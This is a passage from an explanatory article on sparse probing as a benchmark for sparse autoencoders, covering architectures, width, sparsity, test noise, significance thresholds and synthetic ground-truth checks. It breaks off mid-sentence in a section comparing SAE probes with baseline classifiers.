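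Accuracy rises gradually, to less than 82% at k = 2 and only 90% at k = 5. An even split between two latents would also give 75% at k = 1, but it would reach 100% at k = 2. An uneven split among many latents would fit the gradual rise, as would absorption by latents for particular complaints. The label may also combine several concepts, because customers give one star for broken products, late deliveries and misleading descriptions. Averaging could lower accuracy further when a mostly factual review contains a single sentence of complaint.

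A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by examining the negative reviews that the best latent misses, much as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". If a few other latents fired on nearly all of them, the likely cause would be splitting or a combined label. If each review instead activated its own specific latent, such as one for "refund" or "leaked", that would suggest absorption. If the best latent fired on only a word or two, the SAE would have detected the complaint, but the averaging would have hidden it.

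## How do design, width and sparsity change the score?

Splitting, absorption and hedging depend on an SAE's design and training, so changing the design should change the score. To measure such effects, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for SAEBench, all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They combined seven architectures with three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0, from 20 to 640, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

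Designs with a sparsity penalty can only approximate a target L0, so the actual values run up to about 1,000. The grid has 7 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 252 combinations, which makes it hard to repeat runs with different random seeds. A small gap between two SAEs in this panel could therefore be due to chance.

### The seven architectures

The architectures differ mainly in the rule that determines which latents fire. The last column ranks them by reconstruction among Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 below 100.

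| Architecture | How it keeps the latents sparse | Reconstruction rank |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest values across a batch, K per token on average | 1 |
| TopK | Keeps the K largest values on each token | 2 |
| JumpReLU | Gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it | 3 |
| Gated | Decides whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires | 4 |
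| Matryoshka | Applies BatchTopK to several nested dictionaries at once | 5 |
| P-anneal | Starts from the ReLU penalty and gradually makes it more like a count of active latents | 6 |
| ReLU | Penalizes the sum of the latents' values | 7 |

Reconstruction here means how well the language model still works when the SAE's output replaces the real activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

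$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's usual next-token prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these were 2.5, 2.6 and 12, the SAE would recover 98.9% of the loss.

Sparse probing separates the designs much less clearly. Karvonen and colleagues report that scores fall within a narrow range across architectures, widths and values of L0. In their paper, they list sparse probing among the metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs score best, especially at an L0 of 40 to 200, but on the project's website they call the design only "near best." Both descriptions can be accurate if the lead is very small. They add that the advantages of Matryoshka SAEs are clearest at 65,000 latents and may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries.

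Matryoshka SAEs can be expected to do well because their loss penalises absorption more than an ordinary SAE's does. Chanin trained one with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and a loss that adds up the reconstruction errors of all three. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" is not. If the "starts with S" latent didn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct that word badly, because it doesn't contain the "short" latent. Adding up the three errors also makes the full dictionary's reconstruction slightly worse, since training no longer optimises it alone.

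At k = 1, the 65k ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 beat every other group in the panel, including the Matryoshka SAEs. This is surprising because ReLU is the oldest of the seven designs, and most researchers would not choose an L0 that high. Lower absorption can't fully explain the result. Absorption generally falls as L0 rises, but Karvonen and colleagues also found more absorption in ReLU SAEs than in any other architecture.

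The ranking of architectures also depends on how well each one is trained. In the beta version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training recipe, ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption. The earlier SAEs had many dead latents (ones that never fire), and the researchers believe these made absorption look rarer than it was.

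### Does better reconstruction bring better probing?

Across architectures, better reconstruction mostly doesn't go with better sparse probing accuracy. At low L0, BatchTopK reconstructs best and Matryoshka ranks fifth, but Matryoshka matches or beats BatchTopK on sparse probing. ReLU reconstructs worst but has the highest top-1 accuracy. That ReLU result comes from an L0 of 100 to 500, where most designs reconstruct about equally well, although ReLU and P-anneal still reconstruct worse than the rest.

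Chanin compared reconstruction and probing on much more similar SAEs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 300 million tokens and three random seeds for each variant. The variants differed only in how many smaller dictionaries he sampled at each training step, from one to four. In all three seeds, reconstruction error was lowest with one dictionary and rose with each additional one. The variant with two dictionaries scored highest on sae-probes at k = 5 in every seed. On SAEBench's default test at k = 1, a different variant scored highest in each seed.

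A developer would therefore have picked one dictionary per step using reconstruction and two using sae-probes, and the default test did not give stable results.

During training, by contrast, reconstruction and probing improve together. Chanin separately trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens, with one seed each, and tested them at regular intervals. Scores on both versions of sparse probing rose for all four SAEs as reconstruction improved. Poor reconstruction can therefore be a sign that an SAE needs more training, even though reconstruction is a poor guide for choosing between finished designs.

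### Width

A wider dictionary has more room to give a concept its own latent, but also more room to split the concept into narrow pieces. Chanin tested two Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the gap between their scores depends on the version of the test. On SAEBench's default tasks, the wider SAE scores 3.4 points lower at k = 1 (72.2% against 75.6%), 3.1 lower at k = 2 and 1.9 lower at k = 5. On sae-probes, the two tie at k = 1, and the wider one scores 0.2 points lower at k = 2 and 0.6 lower at k = 5.

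The SAEBench results look like feature splitting. The wider SAE loses the most accuracy when the probe uses a single latent, and adding latents recovers part of the loss. The sae-probes results don't fit that explanation, because there the gap grows slightly with k.

These are also just two SAEs, and they may differ in more than width. The smaller one has an L0 of 124.7, and the larger one's could be different. Google DeepMind trained the smaller SAE on 4 billion tokens and the larger one on 8 billion. Chanin averaged five runs of each test, which reduces the noise in the test but doesn't show how much two SAEs of the same width would differ.

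Karvonen and colleagues compared more SAEs and still found no simple rule. In the beta release, wider dictionaries always did worse on sparse probing in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, while the results in later layers were mixed. In the main panel, they observed that most architectures get worse at detecting and separating concepts as they grow from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Their clearest evidence for this comes from absorption and from removing spurious correlations, and they say that width makes little difference to sparse probing. Reconstruction improves with width in every architecture.

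Since all the SAEs in that panel trained on the same number of tokens, the wider ones had less training per latent. At an L0 of 80, 500 million tokens produce 40 billion firings. If every latent fired equally often, each would fire about 9.8 million times in a dictionary of 4,096, but only 610,000 times in one of 65,536. Some of the apparent effect of width could come from rare latents that had too few examples to learn from.

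Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried to fix that problem directly in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. An ordinary encoder computes most latents in one pass, each from a single weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Instead of using an encoder, their design, BeFOND, starts with a guess and revises it over ten rounds, in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. Once one latent accounts for part of an activation, a similar latent no longer fires for that same part. A second change, to the learning rule, compensates for how few updates rare latents receive.

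BeFOND and several other designs were trained on Gemma-2-2B's layer 12 activations from 50 million tokens, at widths from 16,384 to 524,288. The activations were first whitened, meaning rescaled to vary equally in every direction so that no single component dominates. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the 113 sae-probes tasks at the largest width.

| SAE with 524,288 latents | Training tokens | Training seeds | Top-1 accuracy |
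|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 3 | 78.9% |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 5 | 77.4% |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU, activations not whitened) | 8 billion | Released SAEs | 77.4% |
| Mean-field baseline | 50 million | 5 | 75.1% |

The standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 points for both BeFOND and Matryoshka, so a gap of 1.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean-field baseline also revises its latents over repeated rounds, but learns its dictionary with a standard optimiser. It did worst of the four, which suggests that repeated revision isn't enough by itself.

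BeFOND leads mostly because it gains more from added width. Its top-1 accuracy rose from 77.1% at the smallest width to 78.9% at the largest. Matryoshka and BatchTopK gained only about 0.6 points each, so at the smallest width Matryoshka was at about 76.8%, 0.3 points behind BeFOND. With five latents, the designs' scores were closer together, and their order on AUC and F1 changed from one width to the next.

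Even for BeFOND, making the dictionary 32 times as wide added less than two points to the sparse probing score. At the largest width, its advantage over BatchTopK was far bigger on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without disturbing others. BeFOND scored 82.7% there, against 74.8% for BatchTopK. This fits the pattern in SAEBench's panel, where differences that are clear on other tests are smaller on sparse probing. BeFOND also takes more computation, because it repeats its inference for every token.

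The wider of the two Gemma Scope SAEs scored 3.4 points lower on SAEBench's default tasks. On sae-probes, however, Chanin found that top-1 accuracy held steady or rose as width increased, as did Vafaii and colleagues. The drop on SAEBench may therefore be partly due to the default test.

### Sparsity

In 2024, Gao and colleagues published the first systematic study of how sparsity affects the score. On GPT-2 small, their probe score first improved and then worsened as they let more latents fire on each token. They warned that the measure was noisy, even with 61 tasks.

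Later results show the same general pattern, but the best L0 is not fixed. On SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues list sparse probing among the tests that sometimes favour a moderate L0, and they suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise across all the tests. The wide ReLU SAEs that lead at k = 1 are an exception, since their L0 is above 200. In SAEBench's beta results, the best L0 for sparse probing also varied a lot between layers of the same model.

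A very low L0 encourages absorption, in which general latents fail to fire when they should. A very high L0 should do the opposite and make latents fire on tokens unrelated to their concept. But this lowers sparse probing accuracy surprisingly little because, as Chanin points out, the probe can learn its own cutoff for each latent.

Suppose a latent fires at 10 on five tokens in every positive text of 100 tokens. It also fires at 1 on a random half of all other tokens, in positive and negative texts alike. Its average activation is about 0.98 on positive texts and 0.50 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 in each group. A cutoff of 0.74 would classify almost every text correctly. Yet roughly nine in ten of the latent's firings in a positive text are false alarms, and a researcher who looked at where it fires would struggle to see what it represents.

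Chanin's experiments with artificial activations show the same tolerance on a larger scale. He trained SAEs of five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, the latents in four of the architectures fired less and less accurately. In the fifth, Matryoshka, accuracy peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. But the latents' directions matched the true features about as well at high L0 as at low L0, or slightly better. Sparse probing scores followed this match more closely than they followed firing accuracy. An SAE can therefore score well at high L0 even if its latents fire far too often.

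Differences in L0 can also distort comparisons between designs. If one SAE has an L0 of 50 and another has an L0 of 150, the difference in their scores may come entirely from sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each new design at several values of L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing it with equally sparse SAEs of existing designs.

### Training length and training data

SAEs seem to reach most of their final score early in training. Karvonen and colleagues tested checkpoints of their 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. They report that many of SAEBench's metrics got most of the way to their final values by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that, but they don't single out sparse probing. They caution that a small numerical gain can reflect a large change in quality, and that wide dictionaries may benefit more from long training.

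An early checkpoint has had less data and fewer updates than a finished SAE. With batches of 2,048 tokens, 5 million tokens amount to about 2,400 updates out of 244,000. At that point, in designs with a sparsity penalty, the penalty was still being phased in, which took 5,000 updates. The learning rate falls only in the last fifth of the run, so no early checkpoint has benefited from that decrease.

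In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by keeping the training schedule and number of updates fixed and changing only the fraction of fresh activations each SAE could use. The resulting budgets were 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They covered four architectures (BatchTopK, Matryoshka, JumpReLU and ReLU) and three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B).

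On Gemma-2-2B, top-1 accuracy stayed about the same as the amount of training data varied by a factor of 100, both for BatchTopK SAEs with 16,000 latents and for ReLU SAEs with 65,000. Some SAEs trained on less data scored higher than the version trained on 500 million tokens.

The results from Vafaii and colleagues support the same conclusion. At the largest width, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's top-1 accuracy after about 6 million training tokens, less than a thousandth of Gemma Scope's 8 billion. BeFOND's design explains only part of this gap, because their ordinary Matryoshka SAE also matched Gemma Scope with 1/160 of the data. Whitening may have helped both BeFOND and the Matryoshka SAE. Top-1 accuracy may also level off early, in which case most of Gemma Scope's tokens did not improve it.

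The choice of training activations also seems to matter little for sparse probing. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Random samples gave better reconstruction, and diverse samples usually gave latents that a language model could describe more accurately. Neither method consistently scored higher on sparse probing.

The dictionaries kept changing long after the probing scores had settled. Ghosh and colleagues compared the latents of each small-data SAE with those of the 500-million-token SAE. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had a close match at 5 million tokens, compared with 29% at 50 million. Perfect agreement isn't realistic, since Chanin cites earlier work in which retraining the same SAE with a new seed reproduced only about 30% of its features. Still, two dictionaries can get nearly the same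 top-1 score while sharing only 2% of their latents.

Even 2% of a dictionary of 16,000 latents is about 320, while SAEBench's top-1 test uses at most one latent for each of its 35 tasks. An SAE might learn prominent concepts, such as languages and news subjects, within the first few million tokens and then learn thousands of rarer ones that the benchmark doesn't test. Or each SAE might find a different but equally good latent for French. The matching rates don't distinguish these possibilities, but a researcher could do so by checking whether the latents that the probes select are among the matched ones.

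## Can the score tell a better sparse autoencoder from a worse one?

Sparse probing can usually separate SAEs that differ a lot. When two SAEs are similar, a gap of a point or two may come from chance variation in the test or in training. The default SAEBench version is especially unreliable at k = 1, the setting Karvonen and colleagues emphasise.

Most of the evidence comes from an audit by Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench. The audit covers six of the suite's tests, including both versions of sparse probing. He measured how much each score varies when the SAE stays the same, whether it distinguishes SAEs trained in different ways, and whether it tracks SAE quality on artificial data whose true features are known.

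### Rerunning the test on one SAE

Chanin ran each test five times on the same 65k Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed and computing fresh activations each time. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise from the test. On SAEBench's default tasks, the standard deviation was 0.9 percentage points at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2 and 0.3 at k = 5. On sae-probes, it was 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 at the same values of k.

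The ranking rule may explain why the default top-1 score is noisy. The seed determines which texts the benchmark draws, and a different sample can rank a different latent first. In the layer-12 results above, French scored 58.5% with one latent and 99.0% with two. If another sample had ranked the better latent first, French alone could have raised the overall average by a point. At k = 5, the probe would probably have used both latents with either sample. On sae-probes, the same jump would move the average by less than 0.4 points, because each task is one of 113.

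The noise also depends on the SAE. For the default top-1 score, the standard deviation was 0.4 points on the 16k Gemma Scope SAE, 0.6 on the GPT-2 SAE and 0.3 on the Llama SAE. With only five runs of each, some of the difference between these figures is chance. On the Llama SAE at k = 1, sae-probes and the default version both had a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

Some of SAEBench's other tests are much noisier. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing a few latents damages the probe for one class more than the probes for similar classes. When TPP removed 50 latents from the 65k SAE, the standard deviation was 23% of the average score, compared with 1.2% for the default top-1 sparse probing score.

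### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a researcher tests two SAEs once each. If each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The scores of two equally good SAEs would differ by less than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$, in 95% of comparisons.

Chanin didn't know $\sigma$, only an estimate $s$ from five runs. He therefore replaced 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is wider to allow for error in $s$. The smallest reliable difference is

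$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

For the default top-1 score, this is 3.93 × 0.9, or about 3.5 points.

Averaging several runs of each SAE reduces the noise. With $S$ runs of each, Chanin's formula is

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

The threshold is 2.776 × 0.816, or about 2.3$s$, with three runs and 2.306 × 0.632, or about 1.5$s$, with five. The audit incorrectly states these thresholds as 1.6$s$ and 1.0$s$, which is what the formula gives without the factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Someone who used the audit's figures would find a difference between equally good SAEs about 12% of the time with three runs and 14% with five, instead of the intended 5%.

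The table gives the corrected thresholds in percentage points, using the noise measured on the 65k SAE.

| Score | Standard deviation | One run of each SAE | Three runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, k = 1 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| SAEBench, k = 5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

These thresholds are rules of thumb, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. They also apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. A developer who compares a new design with six others has six chances to mistake noise for a real difference.

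The two Gemma Scope SAEs show why repeated runs are useful. The 16k SAE leads the 65k one by 3.4 points on the default top-1 test, just short of the 3.5-point threshold for single runs. Chanin ran each SAE five times, which lowers the threshold to 1.3 points, so the gap is almost certainly real for these two SAEs. On sae-probes at k = 5, the gap is only 0.6 points, which is too small for single runs to establish but twice the threshold for five runs.

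The same arithmetic weakens Korznikov and colleagues' comparison of ordinary SAEs, which scored 0.72, with partly random ones, which scored 0.69. If those are top-1 scores from single runs, the three-point gap is too small to show that the ordinary SAEs did better.

Some developers allow for this noise. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tunes an existing SAE to reconstruct activations better. On SAEBench's eight dataset entries, a probe on all the latents averaged 93.69% accuracy before fine-tuning and 93.71% after. No entry changed by more than 0.3 points, which was about the probe's seed-to-seed noise. The paper uses the result only to show that fine-tuning did no harm, and does not claim better interpretability.

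### Luck in training

The thresholds above can establish that one particular SAE scores higher than another, but they aren't enough to show that its design is better, because retraining the same design with a new seed gives a different SAE and a different score.

Vafaii and colleagues measured this variation on sae-probes. In one of their baseline configurations for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, five training seeds gave an average top-1 accuracy of 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. That is about four times the noise Chanin found when he retested a single Gemma Scope SAE. With this larger standard deviation, his single-run formula gives a threshold of about 1.6 points instead of 0.4. At k = 5, the standard deviation across training seeds was 0.2 points, about the same as the retesting noise.

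Chanin's Matryoshka experiment shows how this affects comparisons of similar designs. A different one of the four variants scored best on SAEBench's top-1 test for each of the three training seeds. This is limited evidence against the test, because random winners would all differ 3 times in 8. On sae-probes at k = 5, the same variant won for all three seeds, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 16.

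A breakdown of the variation in the scores gives stronger evidence than which variant scored highest. Chanin divided the variation in each score into differences between the four variants, differences between training seeds of the same variant, and changes between checkpoints of the same training run. Even if all four variants were equally good, their averages would differ somewhat by chance, because each average covers only three seeds. The last column of the table gives the share of variation expected from these chance differences, which is about a third of the training-seed share. All figures are percentages.

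| Score | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between checkpoints | Between variants, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, k = 1 | 5 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| SAEBench, k = 5 | 9 | 64 | 26 | 21 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27 | 8 | 65 | 3 |
| sae-probes, k = 2 | 15 | 34 | 50 | 11 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 25 | 9 | 66 | 3 |
| sae-probes, k = 16 | 17 | 21 | 62 | 7 |
| Reconstruction error | 39 | 0 | 61 | 0 |

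On SAEBench's default tasks, the variants differ by less than expected by chance, so the test gives no reason to prefer any of them. On sae-probes, they differ by eight to ten times the amount expected by chance at k = 1 and k = 5. With this many variants and seeds, chance is unlikely to produce a ratio above about four.

However, the ratio is much lower for sae-probes at k = 2 and k = 16, and neither score clearly separates the variants. It isn't obvious why probing with five latents should separate them when probing with two doesn't. Chanin warns that estimates from three seeds are imprecise, and he examined 34 scores, so the good results at k = 1 and k = 5 need replication.

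Different values of k can also rank the same SAEs differently. On one training seed, SAEBench's default test ranked four SAEs at k = 1 and k = 10, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.4, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Chanin calls this "a single metric family disagreeing with itself". But four SAEs can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 9 of them would give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so this is weak evidence that the two versions of the score conflict. Still, a developer could have reached opposite conclusions by choosing a different k.

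Both versions distinguish SAEs better when the SAEs are less alike. Chanin's two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs use either 50 or 100 latents per token. For each score, he divided the spread between the four SAEs by that score's typical fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, depending on k, 4.2 for the default top-1 score, and 14.2 for reconstruction error. He trained each SAE only once, so some of the spread could still come from random variation in training.

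Even when the same design scores higher on both versions, the size of its lead can differ. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares a new design, the MF-SAE, with existing SAEs of the same width at two layers and two sparsity levels. The MF-SAE beat these baselines in all four settings on SAEBench's default tasks, but did only marginally better on the 113 sae-probes tasks. The default results alone would have suggested a more general improvement.

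### Checking the score against known features

Even a perfectly repeatable score could measure the wrong thing. Nobody knows a real model's true features, so in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from a dictionary they wrote themselves.

The dictionary has 16,384 features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To make an activation, the generator chooses which features are present, gives each a strength and adds up the results:

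$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if it is absent) and $b$ is a fixed offset. On average, 34 features are present at once. Some are common and others very rare, like words in a language.

About two-thirds of the features are arranged in trees. A feature can appear only if its parent does, and features with the same parent never appear together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included these relationships because they cause absorption in SAEs. They report that their artificial data reproduces several patterns from real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs recover features well despite reconstructing activations poorly.

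The main measure of quality is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and that feature's direction. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 with two features, and latent B has 0.8 and 0.4. Both are closest to the first feature, but only one can be paired with it. The best pairing matches A with the first feature and B with the second, for an MCC of 0.65. An SAE therefore gets no credit for learning one feature many times.

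The experiments with artificial activations in Chanin's audit use this dictionary. His 35 SAEs had a quarter as many latents as there are true features, because an SAE for a real model probably also has too few latents. He assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He then ran sparse probing with 92 tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 was present, and compared the SAEs' ranking on these tasks with their ranking on MCC.

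| What the probe must detect | Correlation with MCC, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature the SAE should have | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of features it should have | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| A combination that includes a feature it should lack | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One feature it should lack | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| A combination of features it should lack | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

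The top three rows show that SAEs with better dictionaries tend to score higher, but the score is only a rough guide. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.70 means the test would put about three-quarters of pairs in the right order, compared with half by guessing. These pairs include SAEs of different designs and sparsities, so the proportion would probably be lower for two variants of one design.

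The best k depends on the task. A single feature should need only one latent, but a combination of features needs several, so the correlation for a combination keeps rising with k.

For single features, the correlation falls at k = 16 because the test becomes too easy. Nearly every trained SAE scores above 99%, although their MCCs range from 0.56 to 0.79, so the scores are too close together to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. SAEBench's language tasks have the same problem at k = 5. The SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 23 all average more than 99.5% on these tasks, which make up an eighth of the top-5 score but barely distinguish one SAE from another.

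The bottom two rows of the table are a control. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, a better dictionary shouldn't help much in detecting it, and the correlations are close to zero or negative. But when Chanin made features appear 1.5 times as often, the correlation for single missing features rose to 0.73. When he made their strengths vary more, it was 0.67. These two figures are less certain because they come from much smaller sets of SAEs, some of them deliberately damaged. He attributes the higher correlations to latents for related features, which can indicate when the missing one is present. A real SAE could therefore do well on a task without having a latent for the concept.

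Sparse probing accuracy tracks the directions of latents more closely than it tracks how accurately they fire. Chanin compared it with an F1 score that measures how well each latent's firing matches the presence of its feature. For single features, the correlation between the two was 0.31 at k = 1 and −0.22 at k = 16.

The artificial test also leaves out the real test's averaging over the tokens of a text, because each example is a single activation. It therefore can't show whether averaging favours the wrong SAEs.

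### The unread decoder

MCC measures decoder directions, while sparse probing uses only the encoder's output. The two metrics agree in the artificial test because an SAE's encoder and decoder are trained together, so an SAE that has learned good decoder directions usually also has latents that activate on the right inputs.

Chanin broke that link in the shuffled-decoder SAE described earlier, which kept its sparse probing scores but lost more than half of its RAVEL score. Its automated interpretability score, for which a language model describes each latent and predicts when it will fire, also stayed at 79.0%. Its score on SAEBench's test of removing spurious correlations fell from 0.21 to about zero.

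Reconstruction error would immediately reveal a shuffled decoder, and no developer would release an SAE with one. Smaller differences between decoders are harder to notice, and sparse probing would not detect them either.

The suite offers few good ways to fill this gap. Chanin advises against both TPP and the spurious correlation test, partly because their scores can get worse as an SAE trains. He recommends RAVEL's main score, but SAEBench provides RAVEL data only for Gemma-2-2B.

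### A careful comparison of two SAEs

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) shows how much work it takes to interpret a small difference. Deshpande changed the training loss so that linear probes would make similar predictions from the SAE's reconstruction and from the original activation. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the mismatch between those predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without making reconstruction worse. Such an SAE might also do better on sparse probing.

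Deshpande tested this on two SAEs for layer 8 of Pythia-160M, one trained with the new loss and one with the usual loss. Both had 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 32. Their reconstruction errors differed by 0.3% and their actual L0 values by less, so neither could explain a difference in probing. He ran the sae-probes tasks at k = 1, 2 and 5 with ten probe seeds. He had decided in advance that the main result would be the difference in AUC at k = 5.

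Deshpande also grouped the 113 tasks into 60 families of related concepts. Scores on tasks about places in California, Texas and Florida, for instance, are likely to rise and fall together, so counting them as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. He averaged over the ten seeds and then over the tasks in each family. To estimate the uncertainty, he drew 60 families at random with replacement, recalculated the average difference, and repeated this 10,000 times.

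The new SAE did slightly worse. Its average AUC was 0.0039 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.0012 to 0.0069 lower, and it scored lower on all ten seeds. However, it scored higher in 29 of the 60 families. Probes on all the latents showed almost no difference. The new loss didn't concentrate the benchmark's concepts in fewer latents.

The interval accounts for uncertainty about the tasks but not for variation between training runs, because Deshpande compared only one pair of SAEs. Vafaii and colleagues found that their baseline's AUC at k = 5 had a standard deviation of about 0.002 across training seeds. If that applied here, two independently trained SAEs of the same design would typically differ by about 0.003, close to the gap Deshpande measured. This comparison is only approximate, because his SAEs came from a different language model than theirs. Deshpande limits his conclusion to this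 pair. The result is good evidence against a large improvement in these two SAEs, but it doesn't establish that the new loss makes sparse probing worse in general.

### Do other measures agree?

If several tests rank SAEs in the same order, we can be more confident that they measure something general. Chanin calculated the rank correlation between every pair of informative scores in SAEBench. The average was 0.44 for the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs but only 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants, which means the tests ranked those variants almost independently. A developer choosing between close variants could therefore find a score to support nearly any choice.

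*CE-Bench* (2025) introduces another benchmark for how interpretable an SAE's latents are. It compares the new scores with SAEBench results for 36 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, treating the SAEBench results as ground truth, and reports that the two broadly agree on the best architectures. Both benchmarks are proxies for quality, so their agreement can't show that either is right, and it has limited value if they share a weakness.

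A more practical check is whether a high score predicts success at something researchers want to do. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations to push a model's output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs of five architectures on three language models. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score. They measured steering by having a language model judge whether the output expressed the concept, followed the user's instructions and remained fluent.

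SAEs with more interpretable latents steered somewhat better. The Kendall correlation was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs of SAEs had the same order on both scores. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with an L0 of about 50, and it disappeared or reversed for the least sparse ones.

Many latents have little effect on a model's output, however interpretable they are. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the latents that changed the model's next-token predictions the most when amplified. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 2. But the correlation between SAEs' interpretability and steering scores fell to 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.22, so interpretability scores were then almost useless for predicting which SAE would steer best.

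Wang and colleagues didn't test sparse probing, so these correlations can't be assumed to hold for top-1 or top-5 accuracy. There is still reason to suspect a similar gap, because the automated interpretability score, like sparse probing accuracy, depends only on when latents fire, whereas steering depends on what their decoder directions do to the model. Measuring sparse probing accuracy on the same 90 SAEs would settle the question.

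### Limits of the audit

Chanin measured retesting noise on three language models but used only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to test whether the scores separate SAEs. The Matryoshka variants trained for just 300 million tokens and may not have finished improving. Their scores might be easier to separate after longer training, or the variants might be equally good, in which case finding no winner would be the correct result. The variants do differ in reconstruction error, but this doesn't show that their latents differ in how meaningful they are.

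The artificial data is similarly limited because it relies on the same hypothesis as SAEs, that a model's activations are sums of fixed feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard success on this data as a minimum standard, since an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real model. A score that tracks SAE quality on the artificial data might not do so on real text.

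Chanin's audit is on the 2026 programme of ICML, a major machine learning conference, and there doesn't appear to be a published reply yet. He still recommends reporting sparse probing, preferably in the sae-probes version, alongside reconstruction error, RAVEL's main score and automated interpretability. For new benchmarks, he suggests more datasets and more reliable probes.

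## Do high-scoring latents make useful classifiers?

A latent can match a concept and still be a poor way to detect it. At layer 12, for example, one latent clearly picked up something about the sentiment of Amazon reviews, but a probe on the whole activation made far fewer mistakes when sorting them.

That comparison suited the ordinary probe, which had thousands of labelled training texts and test texts from the same source. SAEs might do better with worse data. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 numbers, so a logistic regression can fit 50 training texts perfectly even if their labels are random. A probe on a few latents is far less able to fit noise. If one of those latents represents the concept, a handful of examples should be enough to set the cutoff.

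### A quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on the 113 tasks that later became sae-probes. They worked mainly with Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their main SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents because AUC rose with the number of latents on almost every task. Probes on one or five would usually have done worse.

They compared these with five baseline methods, all using the language model's own activation at the last token:

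- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activation's principal components
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network

In practice, a researcher would try several methods and keep the one that did best on held-back validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated this with a design they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the baseline with the highest validation AUC and recorded its AUC on the test texts. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and picked again. The benefit of having SAE probes is

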